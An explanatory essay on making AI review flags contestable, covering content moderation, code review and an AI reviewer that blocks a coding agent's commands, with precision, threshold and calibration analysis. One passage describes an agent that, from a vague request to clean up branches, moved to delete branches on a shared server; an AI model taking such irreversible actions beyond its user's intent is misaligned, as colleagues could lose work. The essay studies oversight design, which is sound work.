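# Designing AI review flags that humans can meaningfully contest

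## What it means to contest an AI review flag

AI systems now check posts on online platforms, changes to software, and the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a person's behalf. An *AI reviewer* is any automated system that examines one of these items and decides whether to flag it. A *flag* is the AI reviewer's claim that an item breaks a specific rule. Some flags automatically trigger a consequence, such as removing a post or blocking a command, while others are only remarks that a person may act on or ignore. A flag is *wrong* when the item does not break the rule. To *contest* a flag is to argue that it is wrong and ask for it to be reversed, and to *overturn* it is to reverse it along with its consequences.

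The *human reviewer* is the person who decides whether a flag stands. Who fills this role and what they already know vary a good deal with the setting.

### A post, a code change and a command

Suppose a social media user quotes a slur to criticise the politician who used it. The platform's AI reviewer flags the post as hate speech and removes it. If the user appeals (formally asks for a new decision), a moderator who works for the platform makes that decision. The moderator knows the rules well and has seen hundreds of similar posts, but has never met the user and may not see the conversation around the post. The user, who is the *flagged person* in this example, knows the context but has no authority to reverse the removal.

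In software, the two roles usually fall to one person. A programmer submits a change to a shared project, and an AI reviewer comments that a new function will crash if it receives an empty list. The programmer then decides what to do about the comment. They know what the function is for and can check the claim by running the function on an empty list, but they may not know the rest of the project well. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied how developers respond to review comments from AI coding tools. Among the comments that developers resolved, 78.1% of Copilot's were on changes written by core developers, compared with only 54.6% of Cursor's and 58.4% of Codex's, so a sizeable minority of these flags went to people outside the project's core team.

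The blocked command comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the AI reviewer for the company's programming agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The reviewer would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Whether the flag is right depends largely on what the user wanted, which the user knows best. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary and the output of earlier commands. But the user may not know exactly what the command would have deleted or who else relied on the branches.

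### Explanation, justification and recourse

Most of the theory about contesting decisions comes from work on loans, hiring and exams, and it needs some adapting to fit AI review flags. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving the person subject to a decision information they can use as a basis for demanding its revocation. They use "revocation" loosely, to include a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. Their definition is deliberately narrow and useful mainly for what it excludes.

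Explaining how a model reached its output matters here only if it helps someone contest that output, and such an explanation is not always necessary or sufficient. A measure of the model's uncertainty about a case doesn't explain the output, as Huang and Grote point out, but it may help show that the decision should be overturned. The mistake may also lie outside the model. In their example, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the bank's record is out of date or a clerk has made an error. Showing Aisha the record would expose the mistake more reliably than telling her about the model.

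Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that contestation without explainability becomes arbitrary. This seems too strong for flags, because a programmer who has the input that supposedly crashes the function can test the flag without knowing anything about the model behind it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard explanation methods are not enough, because they reveal errors somewhere among similar cases without giving sufficient grounds to overturn the decision in the contested case.

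Huang and Grote use *justification* to refer to whether an organisation can defend using the model at all, for everyone it affects. The developers and the organisation bear the burden of proof, and the relevant evidence is the model's track record, its fairness and the legitimacy of the rules it applies. Someone who contests a single decision bears the burden themselves. An organisation may be well justified in using a model that is right 95% of the time, but a person whose case the model got wrong still has to show that it made a mistake.

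People can also win their individual cases while an indefensible system carries on. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the Australian scheme known as robo-debt, which matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts against recipients. The letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. Many people who received a notice never contested it. Others went to a tribunal and had their debts overturned on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept it running and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action.

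*Recourse* is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have earned an interview. This advice assumes the rejection was correct, so it doesn't help anyone who was wrongly rejected. In a setting borrowed from Freiesleben and colleagues, a student whom a detection system wrongly accuses of cheating can't benefit from advice to stop cheating. A platform that invites a user to edit a post and try again is also offering recourse.

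Auto mode also relies on recourse, but offers it to the agent. When the AI reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. The matter goes to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says a wrong flag sets the agent back by a single retry. This is a sensible way to keep long tasks moving, but it also means that a wrong flag can pass without anyone contesting it or even learning that it was wrong.

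Disputes about the rule itself are a separate matter. A student might argue that schools should not penalise the use of AI in exams, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such arguments aside to focus on whether the decision maker applied its own principles correctly. The same distinction is useful for flags. A user who thinks the platform's hate speech rule is too broad may well be right, but that is an argument for changing the rule, which a moderator deciding one appeal can seldom do.

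### Enough to trigger a review, enough to overturn

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how strong the information must be. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the original decision. They base their own definition on the triggering standard, which is less demanding. What counts as compelling under either standard depends on the field's rules of evidence.

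The removed post shows the gap between the standards. The user's statement that she was quoting somebody should be enough to make a moderator look again. But if the moderator sees only the sentence that the AI reviewer saw, they have little more reason to restore the post than before. A link to the politician's original remark would give them a reason. The programmer can already see the flag and dismiss it, so no one has to be persuaded to open a review, and all that matters is whether the evidence meets the overturn standard. The agent's user falls somewhere between the two, because they can say at once whether they wanted the deletion but may never learn that it was blocked.

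### How the idea developed

Hirsch and colleagues introduced contestability as a design principle in 2017, while developing a system that evaluated psychotherapists' work. They worried that people might use its output as a blunt assessment tool. According to Lyons and colleagues, Hirsch's team recommended testing to improve the model's accuracy, traceable output with explanations and confidence scores, user training, and continued monitoring. The therapists were both expert users of the system and the people it assessed, much like programmers who receive flags on their own code. Mulligan later argued similarly in *Shaping Our Tools* that a focus on contestability keeps health-care professionals more actively engaged with clinical decision-support software than existing laws and professional standards do.

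Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people, expert or not, a right to contest certain significant decisions that a machine makes alone, though it doesn't specify how the review should work. Australia later proposed contestability as a separate ethical principle, and its government invited comments in 2019. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contestability. The respondents disagreed about whether it was an end in itself or a means to other goals, such as accountability. Most pictured an appeal after the decision, similar to existing appeals against human decisions, and few asked whether procedures designed to catch human errors would also catch a machine's. The submissions came mainly from academics and the private sector, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public wants. Lyons and colleagues also cite an earlier survey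 by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many reported problems with the appeal process, such as missing instructions or no reply.

The most comprehensive account is the design framework that Alfrink and colleagues published in 2022, which they drew from a systematic review of the literature. They treat contestability as openness to human intervention at every stage of a system's life, and they identify five features that support it:

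- built-in safeguards, which limit what the system can do alone, for example by running its decisions past a second, independent system and sending disagreements to a person
- interactive control, which lets people correct or override an output directly
- explanations, which should cover why the decision is a good one as well as how the system arrived at it
- human review and intervention requests, which connect the affected person with somebody who has the authority to change the result
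- tools for scrutiny, such as documentation and performance records, with which affected people and outsiders can examine the system as a whole

The framework also includes six development practices, among them monitoring after release and third-party oversight. It is based on a small number of academic papers, and testing it in practice was left for later. Huang and Grote object that many of its concerns belong under justification. Their objection is strongest against the tools for scrutiny, since a record of the AI reviewer's average performance does little to help a moderator decide on a single post. It applies less to interactive control and human review, because people use these to overturn flags.

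### Judging contestability by results

A platform could supply all five features and still restore hardly any of the posts it had wrongly removed, so it makes more sense to judge contestability by what happens to the flags. A type of flag, together with the procedure for handling it, is meaningfully contestable if a human reviewer with ordinary time and skill overturns most wrong flags without overturning many right ones. The test applies to a type of flag because a single case cannot yield a rate.

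The test needs two numbers. The *correct-overturn rate* is the share of wrong flags that human reviewers overturn, and the *wrong-overturn rate* is the share of right flags that they overturn. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, explains why neither number is enough by itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that act as overseers, accepting or rejecting recommendations. It separates sensitivity, which is how well the overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting one. Both measures suit a human reviewer equally well. For a person judging flags, sensitivity is

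d′ = z(correct-overturn rate) − z(wrong-overturn rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve.

A moderator who handles 100 wrong flags and 100 right ones, and overturns 80 of the wrong flags and 10 of the right ones, has a d′ of about 2.1. If the moderator overturns 95 of the wrong flags after a redesign of the screen, but also 32 of the right ones, d′ is still about 2.1. The moderator has become more suspicious of the AI reviewer but no better at spotting its mistakes. A moderator who overturned 80 of each would have a d′ of zero.

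Research on reliance makes the same distinction in different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The ability to act matters because a reviewer may see that a flag is wrong but have no way to reverse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore includes both the ability to notice problems and the opportunity and resources to override the system among the requirements of effective oversight. The correct-overturn rate captures both failures to notice a wrong flag and failures to reverse it.

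The phrase "ordinary time and skill" excludes demonstrations in which an expert spends an afternoon on one flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no flag to assess, so these figures are not overturn rates, but they suggest that a rate measured on fresh reviewers will make a procedure that people use all day look better than it is.

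*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) instead uses a procedural test, which is whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. This is much easier to check, and people may deserve a fair hearing whatever its effect on accuracy. But a prompt and impartial moderator who cannot see the conversation around a post may keep confirming wrong removals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) favors judging by results, and calls human oversight "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

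Judging by results requires knowing which flags were wrong. Running the program will often settle this for code, but posts may need a panel of careful readers, who may not agree. Testers can also mix in known errors, as *Beyond Accuracy* does with recommendations.

The numbers that "most" and "many" stand for also depend on the setting. A platform can take down a wrongly restored post the next day, but if a user wrongly approves a flagged command that deletes shared branches, colleagues may permanently lose work. It is reasonable to require a very low wrong-overturn rate for such commands, even though more wrong blocks will then stand.

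## How many flags are wrong: base rates, thresholds and stated confidence

An AI reviewer can be right about 99% of harmless posts and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Harmless posts may outnumber harmful ones by hundreds to one, so even if the reviewer flags only a small share of them, those mistakes can outnumber the harmful posts it correctly flags.

### From prevalence to precision

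*Prevalence* is the share of all items that break the rule. *Recall* is the share of those rule-breaking items that the AI reviewer flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Together they determine *precision*, the share of flags that are right:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, and the AI reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 posts that break the rule and 9,950 of the 995,000 that don't, so its precision is 4,500 / 14,450, or 31%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 33%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 995 wrong flags and raise precision to 82%.

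Prevalence can be well below 0.5% for a single rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, and at 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even the AI reviewer with the lower false positive rate would have a precision of only 47%.

Test results can hide this problem, because test sets often contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, flagged 5.7% of the harmless items and missed 24.9% of the harmful ones, so about 93% of its flags were right. If only 0.5% of the items had been harmful, the same error rates would have made about 6% of its flags right. The 6% figure is probably too low for ordinary posts, because the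 test includes harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, but it shows that precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in use.

A platform's reported error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Only the second figure helps a moderator judge how likely a flag is to be wrong. By mid-2026, Meta put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a sample of the items the company acted against. The figures therefore cover decisions by staff as well as automated systems, and don't isolate the AI reviewer's precision.

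Precision can be far lower for a particular language or rule. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* cites an internal Facebook document from December 2020, which said that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. This is presumably the share of flags that were wrong, which means a precision of 23%, because a false positive rate of 77% would have meant flagging most harmless posts in Arabic. Human reviewers did not always correct the errors. They agreed with the algorithms about a post by a user named El Sokkari, and an internal investigation found that staff who reviewed a set of El Sokkari's posts wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, say that researchers in the region still report overzealous moderation.

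### Choosing the threshold

Many AI reviewers give each item a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rule, C_false the cost of a wrong flag and C_miss the cost of missing a violation. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

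p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrong flag and a miss are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A flag that just clears this threshold will be wrong about ten times out of eleven, but raising it still does less harm on average than not raising it. Designers who fear misses therefore choose settings that produce many wrong flags and rely on people to remove them. They may also underestimate the harm of a wrong flag (C_false), because much of it falls on the flagged person.

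In Hu's results, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. When Hu weighs both kinds of error together, OLMo ranks best if harmful content is rare, although it misses more than half of that content. Counting a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong flag favours models that miss less.

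Meta, by contrast, raised its threshold in 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The following month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and acknowledged that they would catch less harmful content as a result. Meta says it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. But violent content and harassment rose on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and removals of hateful posts fell to their lowest level since 2018. The higher threshold can't explain all of this, because Meta had also stopped scanning for less serious violations unless somebody reported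 them.

### When human review helps

Human reviewers remove some wrong flags, but they also overturn some right ones. With a correct-overturn rate of a and a wrong-overturn rate of b, review reduces the total harm only if

wrong flags × a × C_false > right flags × b × C_miss

In the first example, there are 9,950 wrong flags and 4,500 right ones. Suppose reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong flags (a = 0.6) and 10% of the right ones (b = 0.1), which removes 5,970 wrong flags and 450 right ones. Precision among the remaining flags rises to 50%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Review helps as long as a miss is less than 5,970 / 450, or about 13, times as harmful as a wrong flag. This ignores the reviewers' time, about 240 hours at a minute per flag.

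The same reviewers are less useful when the AI reviewer is better. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would overturn only 597 wrong flags and still overturn 450 right ones, so review would do net harm if a miss were more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong flag. A platform that improves its AI reviewer should therefore also reduce its human reviewers' mistakes, or send them only the flags most likely to be wrong.

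A correct-overturn rate of 0.6 may also be too high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers examined brain scans on which an AI system had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Very experienced readers still rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings, moderately experienced readers in 47%, and inexperienced readers in 23%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. If the correct-overturn rate a were 0.23 in the first example, review would stop helping once a miss was about five times as harmful as a wrong flag.

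Human review can reduce accuracy when people know less than the AI reviewer and have nothing to check its claim against. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector and asked them to decide whether personal accounts were true. Scores give the probability of ranking a random true account above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The more accurate version of the detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Most people are poor at spotting lies from text, so the participants had little to add.

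The prospect of review also changes the best threshold. If reviewers will overturn a share a of wrong flags and b of right ones, flagging is worthwhile when

p > (1 − a) × C_false / ((1 − a) × C_false + (1 − b) × C_miss)

Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful as a wrong flag. Without human review, it makes sense to flag any item with more than a 9% chance of being a real problem. If reviewers overturn 60% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones, that threshold falls to about 4%. A designer can therefore justify many additional doubtful flags by pointing to the reviewers. But if reviewers confirm nearly every flag, most of the additional wrong flags will stand.

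### Can the stated confidence be trusted?

All of these thresholds assume that the AI reviewer's score is a reliable probability. A reviewer is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the flags it gives 80% confidence are right. Language models are often poorly calibrated. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), models such as GPT-4o mostly reported confidence of 90–100% when acting as judges, but their accuracy was well below that.

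Newer models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them how likely each of their answers was to be right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone. Companies have since released stronger models.

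Part of the problem comes from the second stage of training, when developers teach language models that can already predict text to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this stage and found that it improved their accuracy but worsened their calibration. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. An AI reviewer that rates a flag it has just raised may be prone to the same bias. Presenting the flag to the model as someone else's claim is a simple remedy worth testing, although the experiment used general-knowledge questions rather than flags.

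*Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence after training by dividing the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident and needed constants between 2.7 and 9.0. The smallest constant would turn a stated 99% into about 85%, and the largest would turn it into about 62%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the decisions or the ranking of items by confidence.

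A score that is calibrated on a balanced test set will overstate the probability of a violation where violations are rare. If half the test items are violations, a confidence of 80% means that the evidence favours a violation by four to one. On a platform where one post in 200 breaks the rule, the odds start at 1 to 199, and the same evidence implies a probability of only 2%. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it always leaves a score of 50% at 50%. Designers also have to adjust the scores for the platform's real prevalence.

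### What reviewers do with a confidence score

Displaying a calibrated score doesn't ensure that people use it well. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people forecasts of rain and of loan repayment, and found that calibration alone did not bring their decisions into line with the forecasts. Exaggerating the calibrated numbers did, by offsetting people's tendency to discount high probabilities and inflate low ones. This fix would be questionable for flags, because following the AI reviewer more closely doesn't help when the flag is wrong. The person contesting the flag would also see a number that designers had deliberately distorted.

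Other experiments found different responses. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made clinicians agree with the AI less and take longer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Loconte and colleagues found that people moved further from the lie detector's verdict as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. This may partly reflect how distance was measured, because an answer near the middle of the scale is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and some of this shift persisted when they later worked alone.

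People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score if they find out when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its confidence alone, and told them the answer after every trial. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. But when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. Moderators seldom get such prompt feedback, and some never learn whether a flag they confirmed was right.

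An AI's confidence may be more useful for deciding which items people should check than for influencing their verdicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both uses at Google DeepMind with an AI system that fact-checked 1,918 sentences. The system judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

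When raters saw the AI's judgement and its confidence on these 280 sentences, they did worse than unaided raters on the ones the AI got wrong. They relied too much on its judgement even though the display showed low confidence. In a later round with more practised raters, a display that combined the AI's reasoning, judgement and confidence lowered overall accuracy.

Routing works only if the AI reviewer is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items that each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Google's Gemma-2-9B but was still 25% for OLMo. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, instead train a separate classifier that combines several signs of uncertainty to decide when to involve a person, taking into account how serious mistakes would be. Even good routing misses errors the AI makes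 with high confidence. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that about 125 of their AI's 236 errors were on sentences that the routing rule would not have sent to a person.

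## The ways a flag can be wrong and the evidence that overturns it

A school that accuses students of cheating only when a well-calibrated detector gives at least a 90% probability of cheating will still accuse some honest students. Those students need evidence about their own essays to clear their names, and what counts as good evidence depends on what went wrong.

### Three versions of one decision

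Freiesleben and colleagues define a contestable decision by comparing what the decision maker did with what its own principles required. Let y be 1 if the student cheated and 0 otherwise. Let x be the true values of the features the detector uses, such as writing style and time spent, and x′ the values in the school's records. The true probability of cheating among students with feature values x is p(x), the detector's estimate of that probability is q(x′), and the risk threshold is t.

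- The *normatively correct* decision is to flag the essay if y = 1.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to flag it if p(x) > t.
- The *actual* decision is to flag it if q(x′) > t.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. "Normatively correct" here means only that the decision follows the school's own principle that cheats should fail, whether or not that principle is fair.

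Suppose the threshold t is 0.9, which suits a school that considers a false accusation nine times as harmful as a missed cheat. The detector gives Lena's essay 0.94, so the school accuses her. If 94% of students with her features did cheat, the flag is epistemically correct, but it is still wrong if Lena is one of the other 6%. If only 70% of such students cheated, the flag is epistemically incorrect even if Lena is guilty, because 70% is below the school's threshold.

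Schools can rarely observe y directly, so most disputes are about the probability. People settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and holding the school to its own threshold also suits negotiation.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

The simplest mistake is an incorrect record. Suppose the log shows Lena pasting in her whole essay four minutes before the deadline, but the log belongs to another student with the same name. With the right log, the detector gives 0.35, which is too low to support the accusation. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a correction like this makes the decision epistemically contestable if the model is otherwise correct. The school could dispute that assumption only by doubting the detector it used to accuse her.

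Lena needs to see the record and have the detector run again on the corrected version. The school controls both the record and the detector, but she is most likely to notice the error. Similarly, an AI reviewer may work from a faulty transcript, a bad translation or an old version of a file. The person who made the item will often spot the problem immediately if they can see the exact input, but may never suspect it otherwise.

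Now suppose the log is accurate, but Lena has a version history showing two weeks of drafts, which was not part of the detector's input. If honest students with her features are 30 times as likely to have such a history as cheaters with the same features, the odds that she cheated fall from 94:6 to about 1:2, a probability of 34%. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. The flag was epistemically correct given the original features, but it no longer is once the drafts are included.

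They base this ground on the principle that beliefs should reflect all available evidence, and offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds only for a threshold of 0.5. With t at 0.9, new evidence might split a group with a 92% chance of cheating into halves with chances of 99% and 85%. The school would stop accusing the second half, and its errors would rise from 8% of the group to 43%. But nearly all of those errors would be missed cheats, and if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed cheat, the total harm would fall by about a third. Extra evidence is still worth having if the school weighs errors by the harm they do.

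The person contesting a flag usually has the evidence that would overturn it. The user who quoted a slur can link to the politician's original remark, an agent's user knows what they wanted deleted, and a programmer may know that other code already rules out the empty list. They need to know what the AI reviewer considered and have a way to submit what it didn't. Deciding how much the new evidence should count is difficult. Nobody has measured the factor of 30 in Lena's case, and it would shrink if cheats could easily fake a history of drafts. Lena would have to argue for how much her drafts should count, and the school would have to use its judgement.

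### When equally good models disagree

Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed, a number that determines details like the order of the training examples. Models that differ only in these choices may be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular item, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the school's supplier could have delivered any of 20 equally accurate detectors, 12 of which flag Lena's essay. Whether or not the flag is correct, at least eight of the 20 are wrong about her essay. In general, the probability that a model picked at random from such a set is wrong about a case is at least the share of models on the smaller side of the disagreement.

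Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the grounds for reversal. A 40% minimum is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken. It would justify overturning the flag if the school had a rule against accusing anyone when equally good detectors disagree.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how much the random seed used in training affects the decisions of an earlier generation of AI reviewers. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public model. At least two versions disagreed on 34.2% of test items. That figure is partly due to the number of versions, since any two of them disagreed on only 8.3% of items. When there was a conflict, typically about five of the 35 differed from the rest. Most of the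 test sets were deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would probably cause fewer conflicts, but the versions also disagreed about some sentences on which human annotators were unanimous.

With language models, the verdict can change without any retraining. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for prompts that are about equally accurate overall but produce different answers to individual questions. Verdicts can also depend on which items share a prompt, a common way to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models judge whether 2,000 social media comments were harmful, in batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches. Shuffling changed 13–16% of the verdicts for five small open models and 8–15% for four larger ones. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 6.5% for the small models. Their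 accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem.

A flagged person can't discover multiplicity by studying the one model in use. Usually only the *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI reviewer, can compare that model with alternatives. Training 35 models for every appeal would be impractical, but rechecking a contested post on its own takes little compute, and Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items this way from the start. If the verdict changes, a person should decide the case, because Xie and Alanwar's results give little reason to think either verdict is more accurate.

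### Right about the facts, wrong about the rule

In September 2026, Sam Illingworth posted a TikTok video warning about a trend in which people shared sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some with threats attached. TikTok removed the video and restored it on appeal a couple of hours later, after it had lost its momentum. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* that the system had correctly detected threats against schools. It erred by treating a warning about the threats as a threat. A fuller record of the video's contents would only have confirmed what the system had found.

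To overturn a flag like this, the user needs some evidence of the post's purpose and the full wording of the rule, including any exception that may protect the post. Decisions on similar posts would also help. The operator holds the rules and past decisions but may not publish all of them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow are not public, so the study used the published rules of an outside labelling service that Bluesky relies on. Adding these detailed rules, with their exceptions, to bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

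Sometimes the rule is too unclear to settle the case. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same full policy, and the models usually reached the same decision. When they differed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one labelled a crude remark about Christ as intolerance and the other as rudeness. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each dispute, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement in the original labelling of all the posts was much higher, at 0.81, so the rules were clear enough for most posts.

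*The Gray Area* (2026) reports that Reddit moderators contradict one another in about one in seven decisions, though some of these are routine corrections. When the rule itself is unclear, more facts about the post may not help. Better evidence would be disagreement among informed readers or inconsistent past decisions. If only half of those readers think a post breaks the rule, a platform that requires high confidence to remove a post has no basis for removing this one.

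A clear rule can also be a bad one. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how language models treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and separates whether a policy allows this use from whether the model follows the policy. If the policy makes an exception and the model fails to apply it, the user can win an appeal by citing the exception. If there is no exception, the flag applies the policy correctly and the dispute is about the rule itself.

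### Why standard explanations fall short

Several standard methods explain a model's decision by altering the input and observing how the output changes. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the case to show which features raise or lower the estimate. Anchors finds a condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases.

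These methods can expose faults in a model. Using German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the model was clearly wrong about something, but this doesn't show that the applicant should have received the loan.

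A toy model from the same paper shows why. Each item has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of a violation. The threshold for flagging is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when it is above. An item at 0.74 gets an estimate of 0.52, so the model correctly flags it. An almost identical item at 0.76 gets 0.48 and is not flagged. The person whose item was flagged can justly complain of inconsistency, but the mistake was not flagging the other item.

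LIME and Anchors have the same weakness. At x = 0.6, LIME would show the estimate falling as x rises, the opposite of the truth, yet every decision within 0.1 of that point is correct. Anchors might show that the model flags everything from 0.26 to 0.74. This reveals wrong flags below 0.5, but a flag at 0.55 is still right. Even when people's intuitions are sound, these explanations establish at most that the model errs somewhere nearby. Most models make errors somewhere, so nearly anyone contesting a flag could say the same.

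Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic, because they ask only whether an explanation justifies a review. In cases of discrimination it can, since a job applicant who learns that they would have had an interview if they were white has good grounds to demand a review. But many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and an employer could choose to disclose only that a PhD would have helped. Checking each attribute separately can also miss discrimination, since a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. Checking combinations as well takes many more tests, because ten yes-or-no attributes can change in 1,023 combinations.

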